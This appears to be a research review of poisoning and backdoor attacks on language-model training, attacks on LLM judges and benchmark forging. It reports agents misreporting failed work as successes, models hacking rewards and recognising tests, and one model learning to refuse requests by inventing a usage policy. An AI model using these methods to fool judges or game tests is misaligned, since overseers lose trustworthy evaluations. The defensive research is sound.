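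The Phantom Transfer attack works across model families. The attacker instructs a teacher model to answer briefly and to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom. The teacher then answers requests from Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset with 52,000 everyday tasks. The attacker deletes every answer that hints at the target, using about 100 search patterns and an LLM judge that rates each answer three times. The remaining answers, such as one converting 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit, look like data for teaching a model to be brief.

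Draganov and colleagues used two teachers, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and fine-tuned four student models on the data they generated. They then asked each student to name its favourite leader, country and so on, using 50 variations of the question. After training on Gemma's data, GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan 80 per cent of the time, Catholicism 64 per cent, the United Kingdom 50 per cent and Stalin 33 per cent when each was the target. Students trained on clean, equally brief answers almost never named the targets.

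The researchers tested 11 defences on the training data. Two versions of a word-frequency check looked for unusual vocabulary. Two versions of an LLM judge looked for suspicious samples, and one of them had a full description of the attack and its target. Another defence used a model to paraphrase every answer. Four statistical methods converted each sample into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looked for outliers or odd clusters. Another defence was a classifier trained on real samples of the poison. The last deleted a random tenth of the data, so it was more a control than a defence.

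The table gives the share of questions on which GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after some of these defences.

| Target | Random tenth deleted | Judge that knows the attack | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

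Draganov and colleagues conclude that no defence on the data reliably stops the attack, and the results in the table support this. They also call the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing marginal, which is too strong, because paraphrasing cut the Reagan figure by more than two thirds. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack altogether, but a real defender would have no labelled samples of the poison to train one on. The judge and the word-frequency checks flagged at most 6 per cent of the poisoned samples, although the same two kinds of filter caught every poisoned sample in a conventional backdoor dataset.

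It isn't clear what carries the trait. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate small habits of wording and framing with particular people and places. Some samples that the informed judge removed from the British data fit this idea, such as a party list that included "bin liners". But the paraphrasing model changed this to "trash bags", and the attack on GPT-4.1 Mini still worked. Open praise may even be less effective. When the team pushed a teacher towards a target by altering its internal activity and left the resulting praise in the data, students usually named the target or something similar less than 20 per cent of the time.

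Phantom Transfer works best when poisoned samples make up a large share of the data, and the main experiments used only poisoned samples. A set of 5,000 samples with 2,000 poisoned was as effective as a set of 10,000 with 4,000 poisoned. A company could therefore weaken the attack by mixing data from several suppliers, provided the others are clean. For backdoors in pretraining, by contrast, a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents was enough. Open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, made Phantom Transfer stronger. With 5,000 of them, Gemma 3 named Catholicism more than half the time, against less than 20 per cent with moderately open-ended prompts. In tests on 30 public figures, larger student models were more susceptible, but the attack's strength varied unpredictably. With Reagan as the target, it reached 96 per cent on one Qwen model and 6 per cent on a Gemma 4 model.

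A version with a backdoor is harder to discover after training. To create it, Gemma 3 rewrote the prompts with instructions to favour Reagan and wrote the answers with instructions to favour Catholicism. Models trained on this data favoured Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Asking the model directly about its preferences revealed something odd in every test of the version without a trigger, but also produced false alarms in 30 per cent of tests on a clean model. These questions worked much less well on the version with the trigger.

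Draganov and colleagues tested only data that a model is trained to imitate, and only with brief answers. The trait may not pass as easily through preference labels, because preference training compares two answers that may both carry it. The direct danger is to the fine-tuning that usually comes before preference training, especially if a company buys a whole dataset from one supplier.

### What if an attacker reaches two stages of training?

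Early research on poisoned preferences mostly studied one training stage at a time. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2024) showed that poisoned preference data can plant a backdoor through the reward model. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) examined poisoned data that makes a model mention a chosen name in a chosen tone. The model generated several answers to each prompt and was trained on the one that the reward model rated highest. A clean reward model seldom picked the poisoned answers, even when the model generating them had been fine-tuned on poisoned data. The researchers therefore recommended getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data.

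That advice protects a company only if the attacker cannot reach both sources. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tests an attacker who can reach both, using Llama 3 and three Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The fine-tuning data contained 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. The attacker added a trigger phrase to some of these requests and replaced their refusals with harmful answers. In the preference data, the attacker added the same phrase to some prompts and swapped their preferred and rejected answers.

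Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusals, about 90 examples, gave the fine-tuned model a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Clean preference training then brought the success rate close to zero. In many cases the backdoor was still there, and a small amount of poisoned preference data could reactivate it, but a company that tested the finished model would conclude that the backdoor was gone.

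The effect was clearest with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that trains a model against a reward model. Poisoning either 5 per cent of the reward model's data or the refusals had almost no effect alone. Poisoning both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest Qwen model. The researchers call this the single-attacker illusion, because testing either stage alone would make the attack look harmless.

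With DPO, the poisoned preference data were dangerous by themselves. The following results are for the smallest Qwen model.

| Refusals poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The researchers treat the second and third rows as equal budgets of 1.5 per cent and conclude that splitting the poison works better. But the percentages refer to different datasets, and half a per cent of the refusals is only about 23 examples, so the combined figure is a poor measure of the attacker's work. The gain over poisoned preferences alone is also modest, although the split attack took effect earlier in training.

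Attackers working independently would probably not strengthen each other's attacks by accident. When the two stages used different trigger phrases, each phrase had a separate effect, and using both at once gave nearly the same result as the DPO phrase alone. The combined attack needs a shared trigger, which suggests one attacker with access to two suppliers, or attackers who cooperate. Using different sources is therefore still worthwhile. An extra stage of clean training can also help. In a pipeline with fine-tuning, DPO and then PPO, a clean DPO stage suppressed the backdoor from fine-tuning so well that a poisoned reward model could no longer revive it. But a backdoor from the DPO stage did survive into PPO.

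### How many labels must an attacker flip?

A dishonest worker at a data supplier may be unable to change any text but can still mark the worse answer as better. Theorists have asked how many of these flipped labels it takes to steer a model to a chosen result. They simplify the problem by describing each answer with a fixed list of numbers, called features, and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them.

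Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, analyse the training of a reward model. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in pair $i$, and $t_i$ the share of annotators who prefer the first answer. Training settles on the weights $w$ for which

$$\sum_i \big[\,t_i-\sigma(w\cdot d_i)\,\big]\,d_i=0.$$

The labels enter this condition only through the sum $\sum_i t_i d_i$, so different sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model. An attacker who has found one set of flips that works can search for a smaller set with the same sum. Matching the sum requires satisfying one equation per feature, and the attacker can adjust one label per pair, so the attacker's freedom grows with the size of the dataset and shrinks as the reward model uses more features. In simulations, attackers could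 use fewer flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

Kusaka and colleagues tested this on an existing attack that flips 5 per cent of labels to make a model's answers longer. On a public dataset of 160,800 pairs, the original attack flips about 8,000 labels, and their method needed 20 to 30 per cent fewer. The reduction was 8 to 13 per cent on a dataset of 73,907 pairs, and there was none on a dataset of 3,820 pairs. On the largest dataset, the reduced attack was also less effective. It lengthened the smallest model's answers by 27 per cent, compared with 55 per cent under the original attack. It still took thousands of flips, more than one worker could easily make unnoticed.

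DPO has a similarly simple structure. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, show that each flip pushes the training by a fixed amount. Write $h_i$ for the gap $r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)$ in the DPO loss, and let $d_i$ now be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. The gradient, which tells training how to adjust the weights, receives $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h_i)\,d_i$ from an honest pair and $+\beta\,\sigma(\beta h_i)\,d_i$ from the same pair with its label flipped. Since $\sigma(u)+\sigma(-u)=1$, the difference is

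$$\beta\,\sigma(\beta h_i)\,d_i+\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h_i)\,d_i=\beta\,d_i,$$

whatever the current weights are. Now let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the honest loss at the weights the attacker wants. Training will stop at those weights if the flips cancel it exactly, so that $\beta\sum_{i\in F}d_i=-g^\dagger$, where $F$ is the set of flipped pairs. Yang and colleagues scale the features so that no $d_i$ is longer than 2, and the number of flips must then satisfy

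$$|F|\;\ge\;\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}.$$

For example, with $\beta=0.1$ and a gradient of length 100, the attacker needs at least 500 flips, and possibly far more. The honest gradient is a sum over all pairs, so each honest pair that conflicts with the attacker's goal tends to raise the minimum number of flips. Almost no honest pairs conflict with false claims about invented animals, which may explain why extra clean data gave so little protection against them.

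Some goals can't be reached with any set of flips, because the attacker can only reverse comparisons that already exist, and these reversals may not add up to the required change. Yang and colleagues give conditions under which a defender can prove that no attack with a given number of flips will reach a given target. The data is hardest to attack when each comparison has a small effect and the effects point in different directions.

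Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, but a quick search can do well. Yang and colleagues flipped seven labels in 50 pairs from a real dataset, took the result as the target, and ran two algorithms that both found exactly those seven flips. Because the test guaranteed that a solution existed, it is weak evidence of how often an attacker with a goal of their own would find one. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the faster of the two algorithms to test versions of DPO meant to withstand flipped labels.

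All these calculations assume that the attacker has the whole dataset and knows the features and training method, which is unusual. A worker who sees one batch of comparisons knows none of this, but someone who targets a company that trains an open model on a public dataset could know most of it.

### Is DPO easier to poison than a reward model?

Theory and experiment seem to disagree about how easily DPO can be poisoned. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who adds new pairs instead of flipping existing ones. They find that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to reward-model training, as the attacker's target moves further from the original model. DPO penalises distance from that model directly, and the minimum number of poisoned pairs grows roughly with the square of the distance. In the sequential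 experiments, however, poisoning 1.5 per cent of the pairs was enough for a backdoor under DPO, while poisoning 5 per cent achieved almost nothing under PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found DPO more vulnerable than PPO in earlier experiments.

The results concern different situations. Nika and colleagues assume that the attacker can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features, and their lower limit for DPO becomes meaningless when the clean dataset is large. A backdoor may also require only a small change to the model, because it leaves behaviour on ordinary prompts unchanged. They also assume that training finds the best model for the poisoned reward. In practice, a model that refuses harmful requests rarely writes harmful answers, so the poisoned reward has few to reinforce. Poisoned fine-tuning can make the model write them, which probably explains why the two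 attacks on PPO worked only in combination. For backdoors in language models, the experiments are the better guide, and they favour using a reward model as long as the fine-tuning data are clean.

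## Can an attacker fool the model that does the grading?

Researchers have fooled most of the LLM judges they attacked, but success rates range from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. The rate depends heavily on the judge model, the wording of its instructions and the definition of success. There is also little evidence given how popular LLM judges are. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their survey and examined 45 in detail, and only eight of those 45 attack a judge directly.

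### What a judge reads and returns

When Heron's maker wants a judge to compare two repairs, software pastes the programmer's request and both repairs into a template. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) breaks nine common templates into their components. Every template contains an instruction to score or compare, and most also assign the judge a role and fix the format of the verdict. Some include criteria, a request for an explanation or an instruction for the judge to write its own answer first. The judge returns text, and the software extracts the verdict from it, such as a score out of 10 or the letter of the better answer.

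The judge model receives the criteria and the answer as one text, so the answer's wording also affects which verdict is likely. If the answer contains something that resembles an instruction or the start of a favourable review, the top score can become the most likely continuation.

An attacker can fool the judge by inserting text into the answer, changing the judge's prompt, shaping how an agent describes its work, or poisoning the judge's training data.

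### Text inside the answer

Anyone whose work the judge grades can try to influence it through that work. Li and colleagues tested this with RobustJudge, a framework that covers 15 attacks and 13 models. They had a small model write deliberately poor answers to translation, summarisation, programming and reasoning tasks, confirmed by hand that the answers were poor, and then added the attacks. The judge either scored the poor answer alone or compared it with a good one.

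The most successful attack combined several simple tricks, such as telling the judge to ignore what came before and making the grading task look finished. It used fixed wording and needed no access to the judge. On translation tasks, it succeeded in 95 per cent of tests in which the judge scored a single answer. When the judge compared answers, it failed to prefer the good one 51 per cent of the time.

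The 95 per cent figure is a poor measure of harm. Li and colleagues subtract the change in the answer's measured quality from the change in its score, and count every positive result as a success. An attack can therefore succeed without changing the score if the added text makes the answer measurably worse. The comparison figure is more informative, though it includes mistakes the judge would have made without an attack.

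Judges were easier to fool on open-ended work. On average across three attacks and four judges, the judges failed to prefer the good answer in 62 to 74 per cent of comparisons on summarisation and code generation, and in about 30 per cent on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge.

The judge's template affected the results as much as the task did. The table shows how often four small open models failed to prefer the good translation under an attack that makes the grading task look finished.

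| Judge model | Plain template | Arena-Hard template | Google Vertex template | Template tuned by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 13% | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 5% | 39% | 28% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 96% | 49% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 7% | 0% | 73% | 2% |

No template was safest for every model. The Arena-Hard template protected Llama completely against this attack but gave Mistral almost no protection. Li and colleagues used OpenChat and a single language pair to tune their own template, which makes the judge produce its own translation first. Over all six pairs, OpenChat did worse with the tuned template than with any of the originals, so their claim that it consistently outperforms the others is too strong. A company that changes its judge model or its template therefore has to test the new combination.

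Hidden text can change the decisions of a model that reviews whole documents. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, placed instructions in tiny white type in 200 documents, mostly research papers submitted to a conference, and had 13 models review them. A human reader would not see the instructions, but software that extracts the text passes them to the model. The most effective of 15 attacks flipped 86 per cent of decisions by Mistral Small, an open model with 22 billion weights. On a subset of 50 documents, no attack changed how many GPT-5 accepted, and the largest increase in acceptances by Gemini 2.5 Pro was 13 per cent.

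Commercial judges may have filters that outsiders can't see. Li and colleagues tested one flawed answer on two versions of an Alibaba judging service, and standard attacks barely changed its scores. They then repeatedly revised the answer based on its scores and added long stretches of irrelevant text. Both versions gave it about 8 out of 10 at some lengths of added text, but one version gave it about 1 at other lengths. Scores that vary this much with irrelevant text are a poor basis for decisions, though a test of one answer can't show how common this weakness is.

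### Tampering with the judge's own prompt

An attacker who can edit the judge's prompt influences every verdict, not just those on the attacker's own work. Al Masoud and colleagues describe experiments on five models in which attacks on the prompt succeeded 15 percentage points more often, on average, than attacks inside the graded text. Few outsiders can edit a company's prompt directly, but a company may copy its criteria from a public template that an attacker might be able to edit.

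*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) shows that an attacker can bias a judge model by editing only its rubric, the written criteria for a good answer, and that the edit can look like an improvement. An automated search looks for rubrics that keep the judge's results on a standard benchmark about the same while changing its verdicts on some other kind of task. On those tasks, accuracy fell by up to 9.5 per cent for judgements of helpfulness and 27.9 per cent for judgements of harmlessness. One biased rubric rewards accuracy and concision and penalises unrequested information, which many reviewers would approve of. Independent evaluators rated the biased rubrics higher than the originals.

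When the researchers used the judge's verdicts as preference data for DPO, the bias carried over into the trained model's behaviour. A random search with no harmful goal also found a rubric with a strong effect, so a company could introduce such a bias by accident. Checking a new rubric against a public benchmark offers little protection, because the attack is designed to pass that check. The company would need to compare the old and new rubrics on its own tasks.

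### A misleading account of the work

A judge that grades an agent often reads the whole trajectory, including the agent's reasoning. The reasoning helps the judge interpret the actions, but it also lets the agent describe a failure as a success.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolates this effect. The researchers collected 800 trajectories of agents doing tasks on websites, then had a model rewrite the agents' reasoning while leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. In one task, the agent had to book a hot spring package from 30 March but clicked 31 March. In the rewritten reasoning, the agent claimed to have selected the 30th, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success, even though the record of the click was still there.

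Inventing progress worked best. GPT-4o wrongly passed 29 per cent of failed runs with the original reasoning and about 56 per cent with the invented progress, a rise of 27.3 percentage points, or 94 per cent of the starting rate. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 90 per cent, is also relative and does not mean that judges passed 90 per cent of failures. Relative figures can make a good judge look bad when its starting rate is low. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose by 117 per cent in relative terms, but by only 7.5 points, from 6.4 per cent. Making the reasoning sound more confident, without false claims, typically added 5 to 10 points.

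A vendor could get a similar effect by changing an agent's instructions. The researchers ran two agents on 50 tasks, telling one to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The agents completed nearly the same share of tasks, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 percentage points.

These results depend on knowing which runs failed. GPT-5 labeled 500 of the 800 trajectories, and its labels matched one human annotator's on all 50 tasks in a sample. That is a modest check, but the comparison between original and rewritten reasoning is still sound because both versions of a run have the same label.

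### Poisoned training data for the judge

Some judges are models that a developer has fine-tuned on graded answers. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in such a judge by training it to associate a trigger with the top score. In their main scenario, the attacker also owns the model being graded and trains it to include the trigger in every answer. Poisoning 1 per cent of the judge's training data raised the average score of the attacker's model from 1.4 to 4.6 out of 5, and 81 per cent of its answers received the top score.

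This attacker could choose which examples to poison and change both their text and their scores. That is almost as much control as supplying a finished judge, and much more than most outsiders have. The next table gives average scores before and after poisoning 10 per cent of the data, with three kinds of trigger.

| What the attacker controls | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
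| Text only, as on a public website | 1.3 → 2.3 | 1.6 → 1.2 | 1.4 → 1.3 |
| Text and scores, as a dishonest annotator | 1.4 → 3.0 | 2.4 → 4.6 | 1.4 → 1.7 |
| Text, scores and the choice of examples | 1.5 → 4.9 | 1.8 → 4.0 | 1.8 → 4.7 |

Tong and colleagues say that poisoning through the web still inflates scores by 20 per cent. That figure matches the result for the rare-word trigger, which raised the score by one point on a five-point scale, but the less conspicuous triggers slightly lowered it. A dishonest annotator is the more realistic threat for a company that buys its graded answers.

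The same researchers also poisoned a model that screens prompts for unsafe content. The poisoned version let through 83 per cent of the unsafe prompts, but the clean version had already let through 45 per cent.

The best defence tested was model merging, which averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base. Both judges had been poisoned, but merging one that scores single answers with one that compares pairs cut the share of the attacker's answers that got the top mark from 93.8 per cent to zero, and their average score from 4.9 to 1.6. Agreement with GPT-4o mini on clean answers rose from 45 to 54 per cent. Averaging probably works because it dilutes the planted association while keeping what the two judges have in common.

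Merging takes little compute, but the evidence for it comes from a rare-word trigger and 80 test prompts. Merging did not reduce the smaller score inflation from web poisoning, where the score was 2.3 before merging and 2.4 after. It also requires the weights of two related judges, so a company that rents a closed model cannot use it.

### Why a judge can get credit for faults it never saw

Companies often evaluate a judge by its recall, the share of faulty runs that it flags. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that this measure can be misleading. Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk and a script that always follows the correct procedure, then inserted one fault at a time into the correct runs. In one type of fault, the agent issues a refund without first checking that the customer is eligible, but the customer receives the same reply as in the correct run.

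A 14-billion-parameter judge model that was given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of faults across four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged. Its input was identical to the input from the correct run, so it could not have detected these faults and was flagging a large share of all runs, including correct ones.

Paired discrimination corrects for this by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

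$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,v(\text{faulty run } i)-v(\text{clean run } i)\,\big]$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if not, and $n$ is the number of pairs. If a judge flags 60 of 100 faulty runs and 60 of their 100 clean counterparts, its recall is 60 per cent but its paired discrimination is zero. A perfect judge scores 1. The judge that read only replies scored exactly zero on all four types. A smaller judge, with 8 billion weights, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99 per cent but it could not tell good runs from bad.

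Showing the larger judge every step and telling it to check each one brought its paired discrimination to 1 on those four types. It flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 clean runs. But it rarely checked the reply against the steps. When Mohammadi added a sentence with an invented promise to the reply, the judge flagged one such sentence in all eight attempts, but flagged the other three only once in 42 attempts combined. It also did worse on mistakes a real agent made on its own, flagging only 6 of 13 faulty runs.

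An attacker can exploit a judge's blind spot by placing a fault where the judge doesn't check. High recall could lead a company to believe that its judge has no such blind spot. Researchers can measure an attack by giving the judge each answer with and without the attacker's added text. *Gaming the Judge* does this for agents' reasoning.

### What a wrong verdict costs

Suppose a judge sorts 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are good, and accepts 90 of the good ones. If it also wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the 900 bad outputs, or 45, then two thirds of the 135 accepted outputs are good. If an attack raises that rate to 50 per cent, the judge accepts 450 bad outputs, and only one sixth of the 540 accepted outputs are good. The judge still accepts 90 per cent of the good outputs, so a test on good outputs alone would show no change.

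In general, if a share $g$ of outputs is good, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the good ones and $b$ of the bad ones, then

$$\text{share of accepted outputs that are good}=\frac{g\,a}{g\,a+(1-g)\,b}.$$

The damage is greatest when good outputs are rare. If 90 per cent of the outputs were good, the same attack would lower the share of good outputs among those the judge passed only from 99 to 94 per cent. In *Gaming the Judge*, GPT-4o was an unreliable judge even without an attacker. At its error rates, if 10 per cent of runs were successful, about 26 per cent of the runs it passed would be real successes before the attack and 15 per cent after it.

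If the verdict is a one-off score, such as the review of one paper, the harm is usually limited to that decision. An attacker who controls one submission in a thousand may get it accepted, but this barely changes the overall share of accepted papers that are good.

A release gate depends on the total share of outputs that the judge accepts. In the example, that share rises from 13.5 per cent before the attack to 54 per cent after it, while the real success rate stays at 10 per cent. A company that requires a pass rate of 50 per cent would release a system that fails nine times in ten. Comparing two checkpoints helps if both benefit equally from the judge's errors, but not if only one has learned to write reports that the judge accepts.

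The consequences are worse when the verdict is a training reward. At a false acceptance rate of 50 per cent, training rewards five bad outputs for every good one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which flaw a model exploits first. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems, using LLM judges as the only source of reward. The best predictor was exposure, which multiplies how often the model produces a trick by how often the judge accepts it:

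$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times b$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the share that use the trick and $b$ is the judge's false acceptance rate for it. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 2 per cent of them and fools the judge 60 per cent of the time earns about three rewards per step. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

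The tricks appeared in only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses, too rarely to cause trouble, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in the fine-tuning data, some in as little as 0.3 per cent of the examples. An attacker could do the same, turning a harmless flaw in a judge into one that the model learns to exploit during training. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports similar reward hacking in a larger model, with 7 billion weights. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments it occurred only on hard problems, where a fake answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so gets a larger boost. The damage in the acceptance example was also greatest when good answers were rare, as they are for hard problems.

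### Do stronger judges, evidence or more computing solve the problem?

A stronger judge often helps. Sahoo and colleagues found that GPT-5 resisted hidden text in research papers that fooled smaller models. Yet Li and colleagues count 83 per cent of their attacks on GPT-5 as successes. This gap partly reflects different measures of success. Sahoo and colleagues counted changed decisions, while Li and colleagues counted any rise in score relative to the quality of the answer. The average rise for GPT-5 was only about 1.2 points out of 10, which will rarely turn a rejection into an acceptance. It could still matter in reinforcement learning, where an answer can be reinforced for scoring slightly above its group's average.

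A judge's size and accuracy do not reliably predict its robustness. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights did worse than GPT-5 in RobustJudge. Attacks on it succeeded 92 per cent of the time and changed its scores more. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, a judge with 98 per cent accuracy was exploited on hard problems every time, while the less accurate model it was built from was exploited in one run of three. The safest of their four main judges was also the smallest, with half a billion weights. Its developers had trained it specifically to check answers, and tricks almost never fooled it.

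Letting the judge reason before it gives a verdict can make reward hacking harder to detect. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models against small judges and then graded them with a much larger one. The larger judge gave lower scores to models trained against judges that didn't reason, which exposed ordinary reward hacking. But it rated models trained against reasoning judges very highly, even though its instructions included a safeguard against answers written to win high scores. One of these highly rated models, with 8 billion weights, had learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them and declare its refusal appropriate. The same approach also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred this model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. No attacker was involved,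 and a company that used a second LLM judge as its check would have seen only high scores.

Checking claims against evidence has worked better, but it can make a judge miss more real successes. In *Gaming the Judge*, a warning to rely on actions and screenshots instead of the agent's reasoning cut the rise in false passes from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Removing the reasoning altogether blocks this attack, but o4-mini then recognised about 13 points fewer of the real successes. The researchers conclude that such measures mostly make a judge stricter without making it better at distinguishing real from invented progress. Mohammadi's step-checking judge is a counterexample. It caught every fault in the steps without a false alarm, but only in a simple simulation with a fixed procedure.

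In RobustJudge, adding a warning to the judge's prompt did not reduce the success rate of attacks that put instructions inside an answer, which stayed at about 60 per cent. A separate model that screened answers first reduced the rate to 27 per cent but also blocked a third of the harmless answers.

Giving the same judge more computation helps modestly. For GPT-4o, raising the number of votes from 4 to 32 lowered the relative rise in false passes from about 93 to 84 per cent. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 eight times as much room to reason cut the effect of invented progress by about two fifths. Mohammadi found no measurable benefit from using three votes, which cost three times as much. Voting cannot correct an error that every vote shares, and all three votes were wrong on 32 of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed.

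A committee of different models can be harder to fool because its members are less likely to share an error. Al Masoud and colleagues report that committees of seven dissimilar judges reduced the success rate of injected instructions to between 10 and 19 per cent, the best result for any defence in those experiments. A single defence failed between 32 and 67 per cent of the time. But Liu and colleagues' model learned a trick by training against one small judge, and the trick also worked on two larger models from another developer. A committee may therefore offer less protection against a model that has trained against a judge than against an outsider using fixed text.

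## What can an attacker do with a benchmark?

An attacker can forge a benchmark score, sway a public ranking with dishonest votes, or use the promise of a higher score to get developers to train on poisoned data. The evidence for forged scores is the strongest, because researchers forged them on benchmarks that leading AI companies use. The evidence on votes comes from simulations, and that on poisoned data comes from small models.

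### Perfect scores without solving a task

Many agent benchmarks score the work with a program, which avoids the weaknesses of LLM judges but has weaknesses of its own. The coding benchmark SWE-bench, for example, gives an agent real bug reports from GitHub and runs tests on its repairs, but the submitted code can alter the test results.

Wang and colleagues at Berkeley built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to audit benchmarks systematically for such flaws. They first reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes.

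| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent can change things that the scorer depends on | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests alongside the submitted code |
| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the reference solutions | NetArena's public code repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench does this with some answers to database tasks |
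| Prompt injection | An LLM judge follows instructions inside the answer | WebArena pastes the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it starts and ends |
| Weak text matching | An answer passes if it merely contains the right word or number | Some WebArena tasks accept long answers that list many possibilities |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task | MLE-bench does not count a run as failed when its scoring code crashes |
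| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer accepts a result that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE takes the reward from a file that the agent can edit |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | AgentBench runs its database tasks with administrator rights |

The classes overlap. SWE-bench's flaw, for instance, counts both as poor isolation and as trust in untrusted output.

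A BenchJack audit has three stages. The coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs, where its scoring code is and where the tested agent's output reaches that code. It then checks for the eight classes of flaw, with help from ordinary code-checking tools, and records the location and severity of each flaw it finds. Finally, it writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks, and keeps improving it. The program has to run the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run, so it can't, for example, edit the final score by hand. A model could therefore discover the same exploits by itself during training.

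Wang and colleagues audited ten popular benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which combines very different kinds of task, the exploit scored below 90 per cent.

BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws, but this count is less reliable than the scores. A forged score proves that the flaws used to produce it are real, but for many of the other flaws the evidence is the coding agent's reading of the code. The count is also a poor measure of a benchmark's security. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in the benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task can do more damage than dozens that each affect a single task.

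The audit shows that people or models could forge these scores, not that published scores are false, but there are documented cases of cheating. IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, scored 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that it copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the project's stored history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61 per cent, or more if it could have solved some of them itself. They also cite the evaluator METR, which saw two 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hack the reward in more than 30 per cent of its evaluation runs.

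Separating the agent from the scorer doesn't help if the answers are online. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes agents on BrowseComp, which tests whether they can find obscure information on the web. After processing about 30 million tokens, the agents began to recognise that they were taking a test and searched for the benchmark's specification.

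### Why some benchmarks can be repaired

Wang and colleagues paired BenchJack with a second coding agent that patches the flaws BenchJack finds in a benchmark. BenchJack then attacks the patched version. After one round, almost none of the original exploits worked. But BenchJack found new ones, and only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

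The researchers continued with AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the four benchmarks that had responded best. Within three rounds, the share of hackable tasks fell from nearly 100 per cent to under 10 per cent on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena.

A patch can correct a mistake in the scoring code but cannot easily move the scorer somewhere else. If the agent and the scorer run in the same process, the agent has many ways to interfere, and blocking one leaves the others open. Benchmarks that stayed secure after patching kept the agent well separated from the scorer, scored the same work the same way every time, and read the agent's output in a strict format.

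This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The researchers picked the four benchmarks because their first patches had worked, so the success of later patches is unsurprising. SWE-bench Pro was among the four even though the audit had listed poor isolation as one of its main flaws. A result of zero also means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The same product, Claude Code, both attacked and patched the benchmarks, and another attacker might find exploits it missed.

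Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest expressing this uncertainty as a price. If an agent told to cheat cannot break the benchmark for, say, $10,000, and solving the tasks honestly costs less, a high score probably reflects real ability. They also recommend hiding random values where an honest agent has no reason to read them, and voiding the score if one appears in an agent's output.

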